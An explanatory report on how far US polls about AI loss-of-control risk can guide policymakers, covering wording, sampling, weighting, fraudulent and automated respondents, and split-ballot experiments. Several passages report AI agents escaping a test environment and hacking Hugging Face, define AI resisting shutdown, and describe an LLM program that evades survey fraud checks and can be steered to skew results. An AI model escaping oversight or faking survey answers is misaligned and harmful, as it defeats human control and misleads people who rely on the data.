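# How reliable polls on AI loss-of-control risk are as a guide for policymakers

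## What polls on AI loss of control measure

Polls on AI loss of control ask members of the public whether artificial intelligence could escape human control, how much this worries them, and what governments should do about it. News organisations, universities and campaign groups commission them, mostly in the United States. Legislators and campaigners quote the results as evidence of what the public wants. A single percentage from such a poll can be good evidence of public opinion or almost none, depending on who answered, what they read before answering and which replies they could choose from.

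A headline about a poll can describe something the poll didn't ask. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published on the technology site Futurism, covers a September 2026 poll that asked people to grade a risk, not to say how afraid they were. The London polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online on 13–15 September for the political news outlet Politico. Landymore reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate". The fullest account of the lower grades, Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), gives 15% for a small risk and 7% for none, which leaves about 15% who gave no answer. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so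 its account deserves some caution, though its other numbers match those in the first two reports.

| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate | 26% | 63% |
| Small | 15% | 78% |
| None | 7% | |
| No answer | about 15% | |

An accurate headline could use any of the first four rows, so it could present people who believe the risk is serious as a minority (37%) or a large majority (63% or 78%). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the third row and added fear, which none of the answers mentions. The answers also don't attach a number to "moderate", so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could choose "moderate" or "significant" without being afraid. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens that spring how advances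 in AI made them feel, letting them choose as many words as they liked, 54% said cautious, 47% concerned and 38% sceptical.

Futurism, The Express Tribune and Sputnik printed the answer labels but not the full sentence that respondents read. That omission matters because the phrase "the end of humanity" does not specify how humanity would end.

### Loss of control, takeover and superintelligence

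Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. The concern arises because developers train AI systems on examples and rewards instead of programming each behaviour. A system may therefore end up pursuing something its developers did not intend, and a capable one may have reason to resist a shutdown that would stop it from doing so. AI takeover is the extreme form, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity or destroy it.

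Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, whether or not people control it. In principle, people might keep a superintelligence under control. They might also lose control of a much less capable system, such as an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that has copied itself to machines nobody can find.

Pollsters rarely keep to these distinctions. Public First's question about destroying humanity covers AI takeover, but respondents could equally have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease in which people used AI as a weapon without losing control of it. The question behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on whether AI models will act on their own to harm people, is closer to loss of control. Other polls concern the technology itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025),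 a survey of 2,000 adults published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, covers "advanced AI", while *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Before comparing percentages from two polls, an adviser has to check that respondents had roughly the same thing in mind.

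### Why polling surged in autumn 2026

In early September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the top US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development. According to Landymore, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. News about AI agents was adding to the alarm. On the day it covered the Politico poll, The Express Tribune also reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack.

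Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and that the data centres that power AI had become an issue in major races ahead of November's midterm elections. Republicans and Democrats in Washington were arguing over how to combine safeguards with competitiveness. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Common Dreams put his call directly beneath its headline about the 63%.

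Pollsters responded with several surveys in under a month. CBS News published its poll two days after Politico. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed, reporting that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, opened by citing "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The Associated Press and its polling partner NORC published a poll in October, as did Reuters and Ipsos. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

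Timing matters when reading any of these results, because one poll taken just after prominent warnings cannot distinguish a lasting view from a reaction to the news. Public First began its interviews within days of the resignation and the Amodei essay, while the warnings were fresh in the news. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

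### Belief, worry, support and priority

Polls on AI loss of control measure whether people believe an outcome is likely, whether it worries them, whether they support a policy to prevent it, and how high they rank that policy among the other things they want from government. Journalists tend not to distinguish between these four measures.

The simplest thing these polls measure is belief. The US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The Politico question also measures belief, but it offered degrees of risk, and its much higher figure of 63% depends on counting people who answered "moderate".

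In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Some 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat. These 46% did not necessarily expect extinction, since a person can worry about something improbable because it would be so bad, and another can think it fairly likely without worrying much. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much their answer should reflect the odds and how much the stakes. YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Headline writers often overstate this kind of answer. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four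 of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) is based on the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat "concerned".

People who see a risk from AI do not necessarily support a policy to reduce it. When Public First gave respondents two positions, 48% chose the one saying that AI was already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the one saying that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of respondents saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk and 44% chose a pause, compared with 70% and 58% of Kamala Harris voters. The two groups therefore differed somewhat more on whether to pause than on whether there was a risk.

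Support also depends on what people would have to give up for the policy. Sputnik reports that 43% in the same poll would accept the United States falling behind other countries if safer systems required it, while 37% would run the risk to keep the American lead. That 6-point margin is smaller than the 17-point margin for the pause, but the two questions differ in more than the mention of rival countries, so the drop is only suggestive. By contrast, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, which probably few people see a reason to oppose.

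Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the whole sample thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, and only about 2% both thought extinction likely and listed AI. So most of the 6%, perhaps two thirds, allowing for rounding, picked AI for some other reason. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, since a voter may care a great deal about AI and still find two other issues more pressing. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading concerns in Gallup's polling just before the midterms.

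### How a poll is made

A pollster first chooses the population the results should describe, such as all adults, registered voters or likely voters. "Americans" in a headline can mean any of these. The pollster then chooses how to sample that population. For a poll on AI in April 2026, Fox News drew names from a national voter file. Interviewers reached 116 people on landlines and 635 on mobile phones, and another 250 completed the survey online after receiving a text message. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, used web panels for its June survey. A sample drawn from a list that covers nearly everyone has different weaknesses from a sample of people who signed up to take surveys, even when the published percentages look equally precise.

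A poll's designer chooses the wording of the questions, their order and the answers respondents can give. Fox News warns in its methods note that wording and order can influence results, in addition to sampling error.

The people who answer a poll never quite match the population, so pollsters weight their answers. If graduates are 35% of adults but 50% of a sample, each graduate's answers count as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate's as 1.3. AP-NORC (2026) weights for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 vote, taking its targets from a large government survey and the official election results. Weighting corrects for differences in these traits and anything correlated with them. If people who were already anxious about AI were more willing to take part, a sample could match the country on all these traits and still overstate public anxiety.

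The margin of error covers only random sampling error. For a simple random sample and a percentage near 50, the usual 95% margin is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For Public First's 2,064 respondents, this gives 2.2 points, the margin it published, apparently with nothing added for weighting. Weighting makes estimates less precise, and the factor by which weighting and sample design increase their variance is called the design effect. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the subgroup tables for its June survey, gives a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters, compared with 3.1 from the formula. Squaring the ratio of the two margins implies a design effect of about 1.85, equivalent to the precision of a simple random sample of about 545 people. Margins are much larger for small subgroups, such as the 55 Hispanic voters in the same tables, for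 whom the formula gives 13 points before any allowance for weighting.

Careful pollsters publish a topline, a document that gives each question's exact wording and the full-sample percentages. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a good example. It reports the percentage of 1,320 adults who gave each answer in June and July 2026, alongside the February and March results for questions the centre had asked then. An adviser who has only a press release should first ask for the topline.

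### The adviser's task

Much of this polling is intended for policymakers. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as analysis "to inform policymakers, media, and the public". Its *New Polling* (2026) reports surveys of voters in close House and Senate races and includes the conclusion of Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, that "we need AI legislation now". In the Senate races, 55% of voters surveyed were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. A senator can learn from this that AI makes voters uneasy, but pollsters would have to ask other questions to find out which bill would satisfy voters, what they would give up for it, and whether they would remember the vote.

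So an adviser has to decide what a given percentage shows about the public and, separately, what it could justify in policy. A figure can be an accurate description of opinion and still justify very little. The checks run from the making of the poll to its political use:

1. Find out who paid for the poll and who answered it.
2. Read the exact wording, and look for split-ballot experiments, in which random groups get different versions of a question.
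3. Look at the answers on offer, including any middle option and any way of saying "don't know".
4. Ask whether respondents held an opinion on the matter before the pollster raised it.
5. Compare fear of AI takeover with fear of job loss, since a general figure for worry about AI may contain a lot of the latter.
6. See what people think once they have read briefings or heard the arguments on each side.
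7. Check how high they rank the issue, and whether it changes their vote.

Only then is it worth asking whether the poll supports a mandate, the claim that the public has authorised a particular policy.

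## Checking who paid for the poll and who answered it

### Random samples and volunteers

Online pollsters use either probability samples or opt-in panels. A probability sample starts from a list that covers nearly the whole population. According to Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, most American probability-based panels draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite people to join. An opt-in panel takes whoever signs up, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys.

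The Annenberg Public Policy Center uses a probability panel. The AI Policy Institute buys its respondents through Cint, a marketplace that connects pollsters with opt-in panels. Bryson Gillette recruited the 2,000 adults in its Future of Life Institute survey by text message and from a panel, and describes them all as "randomly selected". If the panel was opt-in, that claim is misleading, because people picked at random from a pool of volunteers are not a random sample of the public.

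In 2021 Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples of about 5,000 people each, then compared the answers with official figures on 28 matters such as voting, health and work. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The margin of sampling error for 5,000 people is about 1.4 points, so most of the opt-in samples' error came from who answered and how honestly. People invited at random to join a probability panel can still decline. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically engaged people are more willing to join, and the opt-in samples did better on that question. None of the 28 benchmarks was an opinion, so the results apply to AI polls only by analogy.

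Weighting can't correct for differences between people in a demographic group who volunteer for polls and those who don't, and one such difference may be how much they use AI. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly over the next decade, compared with 29% of heavy users. People who fill in online surveys for money may well use AI more than average. A panel with 10 percentage points too many heavy users and 10 too few non-users would understate this pessimism by about 2.5 points. The AI Policy Institute weights for gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, which would remove only part of such an error. If its panel were skewed this way, the advocates' poll would make the public look less worried than it is.

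### What the margin of error covers

Weighting reduces precision because a few people with large weights can move the overall result. It multiplies the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is roughly the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Suppose half a sample are graduates with a weight of 0.7 and half are non-graduates with a weight of 1.3. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (0.49 + 1.69) ÷ 2, or 1.09. The variance rises by 9%, so 1,000 respondents give the same precision as about 917 unweighted ones. Real surveys adjust for several traits at once, which spreads the weights further.

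If a poll publishes its sample size and margin of error, an adviser can work out its design effect by comparing that margin with the margin for a simple random sample of the same size (the "simple margin" below). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

| Survey | Respondents | Simple margin | Published margin | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin for a subgroup of 200 |
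|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 | 1.85 | 545 | ±9.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±2.7 | ±3.5 | 1.67 | 790 | ±9.0 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | 1.00 | 2,000 | ±6.9 |

Bryson Gillette weighted its sample but published the margin of error for an unweighted sample. If its design effect were similar to those of the other two polls, its margin would be about 3 points. A margin of that size hardly affects the finding that nearly three quarters of adults want slow, heavily regulated development.

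Margins of error are wider for subgroups. The last column assumes that the design effect is the same in a subgroup as in the whole sample. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a subgroup of 200 people has a simple margin of 6.9 points, and multiplying by the square root of the 1.85 design effect raises it to 9.4. A reported 50% could then easily be 41% or 59%. The margin on a difference between two such groups is about 13 points. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", citing the 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans who want an off switch. It interviewed about 339 Republicans. If it interviewed about as many Democrats, the margin on that 5-point gap is about 7 points, so the real gap could be nothing or 12 points.

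These margins of error don't account for people who never saw the invitation, refused it, misread the question or lied. An opt-in panel isn't drawn at random from the public, so its margin also depends on the assumption that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

### Careless and false respondents

Some people who sign up for paid surveys click through them without reading. In February 2022 Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Of those who gave their age as under 30, 12% said yes, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic, though the true share rounds to zero. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same statement to its own probability panel, and 3% of that age group agreed.

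*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a larger test at Pew. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents and included four claims that were almost certainly false for everyone. About 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 9% said they had received payments from a railway agency abolished in 1920, 8% said they had served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 6% said they used a social network Pew had invented. In all, 18% said yes to at least one.

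Such answers distort rare opinions most. Suppose that 10% of a sample are false respondents and that 80% of them agree with any statement. If 3% of genuine respondents hold an opinion, the poll will report 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 80, or about 11%, more than three times the true figure. If 60% hold it, the poll will report 62%. A finding that most people worry about AI can therefore remain correct despite many careless answers, but a finding that a small minority thinks extinction is certain might not. The order of the answers also matters. Across 13 questions in Mercer's survey, putting an answer first raised its share by about 7 points on average, so a scale that starts with "almost certain" could inflate that answer.

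Pollsters can remove some of the false respondents. When Mercer dropped everyone who failed a trap question, the share saying yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%, and the average effect of answer order fell from 7 points to 3. Keeping only people whose names and addresses matched a voter file, a method campaign pollsters favour, made both problems worse, because many genuine respondents wouldn't give their details. Mercer and the AI Policy Institute both drew their samples from a Cint marketplace. The institute kept people who failed its attention checks but gave their answers less weight.

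Estimates for young people need particular care because false respondents often claim to be under 30, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. In the AI Policy Institute's opt-in survey, voters under 35 were the least worried age group, with 41% more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's probability panel, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The questions, age bands and populations all differ, so false respondents may not be the cause, but an adviser still shouldn't tell a legislator that young people are relaxed about AI based on the first survey.

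False respondents are also a problem in polls outside the United States and on subjects other than AI. Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* links them to the withdrawal of a widely publicised 2024 survey that had reported a rise in church attendance in Britain.

### Automated respondents

Trap questions catch careless people, but a language model can pass them. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a program that completes surveys by itself and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). It ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that was already dated by late 2026. Westwood gave it a prompt of about 500 words, a persona with an age, education, income and home state, and a memory of its earlier answers. The program paused for a realistic reading time and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed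 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and it declined nearly all the tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN.

Whoever runs such a program can also choose which party its answers favour. Adding an instruction to favour Republicans raised the Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38% to 97%, but hardly changed the personas' declared party allegiance. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign.

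Those polls were nearly tied, and a larger lead takes more fake respondents to erase. In Public First's poll for Politico, pausing AI development led by 17 points, or about 350 of the 2,064 respondents, so erasing that lead would take about 350 fakes. Erasing the 6-point lead for safer systems over keeping ahead of other countries would take about 125.

Such programs may not be common on commercial panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up an account on a panel that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded research, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably automated,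 but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimate so far of how often AI agents answer online surveys. The researchers first had 211 people take their survey in person to see how often humans fail tests for AI. Only 2.4% failed any of the five most reliable tests, whereas commercial AI agents working from a simple prompt always failed. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. It was 11.8% on Cint Theorem, but that was only nine of 76 respondents. Some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text.

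One agent, whose designer knew the tests in advance, went undetected. It cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider such agents too expensive for people who fill in surveys for money. The cost would matter less to someone who wanted to change a poll's result. 350 fake respondents would cost about $2,200, though that person would still have to get them onto the panel and into the sample.

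### A pollster with no respondents

On 20 October 2026 the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been fabricating election polls. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe how the firm passed the checks at their own poll-averaging site. They had asked who ran the firm, confirmed that one of the two people named had worked in polling, and reviewed its account of its methods. Wedgewood also sent them raw data, which it had made up. Their questions about its polling led to the admission. By then the fake numbers had spread to AI chatbots and search tools. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, found 869 answers from these tools that quoted a Wedgewood poll, so an adviser who had asked a chatbot for the latest figures could have received invented ones.

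Requiring basic disclosure stops some fakes. Two months earlier, PBS News reports, the New York Times and FiftyPlusOne had left out polls from Median Strategies because the firm hadn't said who ran it. But Wedgewood supplied names, methods and data, and its polls still got through. Election polls can at least be checked against the result, but nobody will ever count how many people think AI could destroy humanity, so an invented AI poll might go undetected for longer. If the pollster is unfamiliar, an adviser should look for a track record and for a similar result from another firm.

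### Sponsors and message testing

The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both want stronger regulation of AI. An AI company or trade association that pays for a poll has an equally clear interest, usually in the opposite result. Annenberg and Quinnipiac polls come from universities. Politico, CBS News, Fox News, the Associated Press and Reuters commission polls as news, and they have an interest too, since an alarming number makes a better headline. Pollsters do not always disclose the sponsor. In August 2026 Strength In Numbers, a polling newsletter and podcast, discussed two firms that had presented polls for political campaigns as non-partisan. FiftyPlusOne requires pollsters to name the sponsor on every poll, and an adviser can ask for the same.

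Sponsors also pay for message testing, which has a different purpose from measuring opinion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups from July and August in which conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and it did not convince conservatives. The researchers replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and the new script had what Engagious calls "a sizable persuasive effect".

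Campaigners can use these focus groups to learn which argument works. The groups can't measure what share of the public already held a view, because they were small and meant to change minds. The contest was also uneven. Engagious describes the opposing, pro-AI script as full of weak arguments. One finding is still useful to policymakers, which is that participants in the first round supported six proposed safeguards whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Support for safeguards therefore isn't good evidence of fear of AI takeover.

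If sponsorship strongly shaped results, advocates' polls should differ from independent ones on similar questions, but they hardly differ on data centres. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 57% of likely voters would rather ban a local data centre than allow one with no AI rules. Over the following weeks the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. The advocates' figure is lower, and the gap is within sampling error.

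The figures on a pause are further apart. Just under two thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported a pause until AI is proved safe, compared with the 48% who chose one in the Politico poll. But Politico asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, while Bryson Gillette asked whether they supported or opposed a pause. Question format alone can produce a gap of that size. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the data centre ban fell by 19 points when the alternative came with safeguards. These two loose comparisons can't rule out a sponsor effect, but they give no reason to discard advocates' polls.

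The institute also reports that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got closely matching results, but the institute gives no figures. Because YouGov used the same wording, the repeat tested the panel but not the questions themselves.

An advocacy group's paying for a poll doesn't make the result false, especially if the group publishes the wording and the data. The AI Policy Institute published the full wording of its June questions along with its subgroup tables, so sceptics can object to particular questions instead of guessing at motives. But publication doesn't show how the sponsor chose the questions. A campaign could use message testing to find phrases that raise support, put them in a properly conducted poll and publish all the questions and data. Someone would have to ask the question in different words to find out how much those phrases affected the result.

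## Testing the wording with split-ballot experiments

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of certain large AI systems. On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults about the letter, quoting its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. They supported it by 69% to 13%. The question mentioned a thousand prominent supporters and no opponents, which critics suspected had inflated the result. Later that month YouGov gave the same introduction to part of a new sample, and only 61% of those people supported the pause.

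An 8-point drop in about two weeks can't be a wording effect, because the introduction was the same. The respondents were different people, the news had changed, and the preceding questions may have differed. These factors also vary between polls by different firms, so wording may explain only part of the gap between Bryson Gillette's and Public First's figures for a pause.

A split-ballot experiment isolates the effect of a question's wording. The pollster draws one sample, randomly assigns each respondent one version of the question, and keeps the rest of the questionnaire identical. Both groups answer on the same days, after the same news. Because the assignment is random, the groups should contain similar shares of Republicans, graduates and people who were already anxious about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

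A split-ballot experiment can still be useful when the sample is doubtful. Random assignment puts about equal numbers of false respondents in each group, so they can't easily create a gap between the two wordings, though they can shrink one. If 10% of a sample tick the same box whatever the question, a wording that moves everyone else by 10 points will appear to move the sample by 9. But random assignment doesn't make the sample representative. If a panel attracts people who like AI, both versions will understate public worry about it, and the public might also react to the wording differently from the panel.

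### Forbidding and not allowing

The classic demonstration comes from *Experiments in Wording Questions* (Rugg, 1941). Pollsters asked one group of Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable group whether it should allow them. Not allowing a speech is logically the same as forbidding it, but among people who gave an opinion, 54% would forbid the speeches and 75% would not allow them.

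Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s with randomly assigned groups and described the results in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become much more tolerant by then, and only a minority wanted to stop the speeches under either wording. The gap between the two wordings was still roughly 15 points or more.

A likely explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like approval, so people without strong views hesitate to choose either. In Rugg's figures, 46% would not forbid the speeches but only 25% would allow them, so at least 21% would have said no to whichever question they got.

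Polls on AI use both verbs. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), one option is that building more powerful AI systems "would be made illegal for the time being", and another is that data centres "would not be allowed to be built in your community". If answers about AI follow the same pattern as answers about free speech, the "not allowed" wording should attract more support for the same degree of prohibition. A pollster could test this in a day or two by asking half a sample whether the government should forbid companies to build superintelligence, and the other half whether it should allow them to.

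### How many people a test needs

Two random groups will differ a little even if they read identical questions. The standard error of the difference measures how much:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that gave a particular answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If a pollster splits 1,000 respondents in half and support is near 50%, the standard error of the gap is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, about 6.2 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

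That threshold is too low to use for planning a test. If a change of wording moves opinion by 6.2 points, random error will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% "power") when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a 5-point gap with that power takes roughly 1,570 respondents for each version (2.8² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05²).

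| True gap between the versions | People per version | People per version with a design effect of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 725 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 4,360 | 8,060 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 18,130 |

The last column uses the design effect of the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll. Few polls on AI have more than 2,000 respondents, so most could detect only large wording effects. A finding of "no significant difference" between groups of 300 is therefore weak evidence that the wording didn't matter. Small effects matter more when the margin is narrow. A three-point shift could turn a narrow majority for a pause into a minority, but it would hardly change how policymakers interpret 80% support for a safeguard.

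### Different words for the same thing

When YouGov repeated its question about the pause in April 2023, it divided respondents into three groups. The first group read only the question, and 58% supported a pause. The second read about the letter and its signatories before the question, and 61% supported a pause. The third also read a short statement of opposition, and 60% supported a pause while 21% opposed it. YouGov concluded that the wordings it tried made little difference.

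That conclusion is slightly too strong for the data. With a sample of 1,000, which is typical of its polls, each group would have had about 333 people, and only a gap of more than 7 points would have been distinguishable from chance. The introduction about the letter could have lowered support by as much as 4 points or raised it by as much as 10. Still, the test is enough to reject the critics' suspicion that the majority existed only because of the one-sided introduction, since 58% supported a pause without reading any introduction.

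Another research group ran a survey that spring, with a question that mentioned both the letter and other technology leaders' objections to it. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. The wording may have lowered support, but so may the different sample, which is a problem with any comparison between two polls. All of these figures date from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so they are useful now as a test of wording but are weak evidence of how many people want a pause today.

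The label on the technology seems to matter little. In 2019 GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a survey of 2,000 Americans by Zhang and Dafoe. The researchers randomly varied whether a statement about the need for careful management referred to "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots". On a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree), the average was 1.49 for "AI", 0.03 lower for "AI and robots" and 0.09 lower for "robots". Neither difference was statistically significant. Zhang and Dafoe also varied the time horizon in a question about whether AI would create or destroy jobs, specifying 10, 20 or 50 years or no horizon, and again detected no difference.

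A null result is evidence that an opinion is robust if the test was precise enough to detect an effect that matters, and this test was. The standard error for "robots" was 0.05, so the data are hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 on a scale that spans four points. The opinion also lasted, since GovAI found even stronger agreement when it asked again in 2023. But this agreement doesn't show that people hold a more demanding opinion. About 82% of Americans agreed in the original survey and 6% disagreed, which left little room for wording to change the result, and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for careful management.

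A more recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tests whether people fear losing control of AI because writers describe it as if it were a person. US adults read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half read versions in human-like language, for example saying that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other half read "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with statements about losing control, such as that humans may one day be unable to turn off advanced AI systems.

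Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. This distinguishes evidence that wording made no difference from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on views about loss of control. For chatbots alone, which are closer to what people worry about, the result was inconclusive. The 718 people in these groups had all passed a reading test, so skimming is not a good explanation for the null result. But they read the articles only once, and years of headlines about what AI "wants" might have a larger effect.

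### Adding arguments and news

Reading one sentence about AI's risks or benefits before answering doesn't change people's support for AI much. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues told some respondents that AI "could spell the end of humanity", and 55% of them supported its development. Support was 58% among people who read no such sentence and 59% among those who read one about AI's benefits.

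A 2025 study in *Science Communication* tested longer texts. In May 2024 the researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's benefits, a parallel article on its risks, or only a brief definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on benefits raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.67. Support for federal regulation changed much less: the article on risks raised it by 0.21 points, and the article on benefits had no significant effect.

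That design has a flaw. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip, so impatient respondents remained only there. If patient people view AI differently, the groups were not quite comparable. This can't explain the main result, because the filter was the same for both articles and they moved opinion in opposite directions. It does make small effects, such as the 0.21 for regulation, less certain. The article about risks also covered mostly everyday ones, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the experiment shows that bad news about AI changes attitudes but doesn't show what news about AI takeover would do.

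Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the 5% level three or four would look significant by chance alone.

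So a quarter of a point is a fair estimate of the immediate effect of reading five alarming headlines. It's less clear which belief changed. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so someone could give a higher rating after coming to think a catastrophe possible, without thinking it any more probable. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

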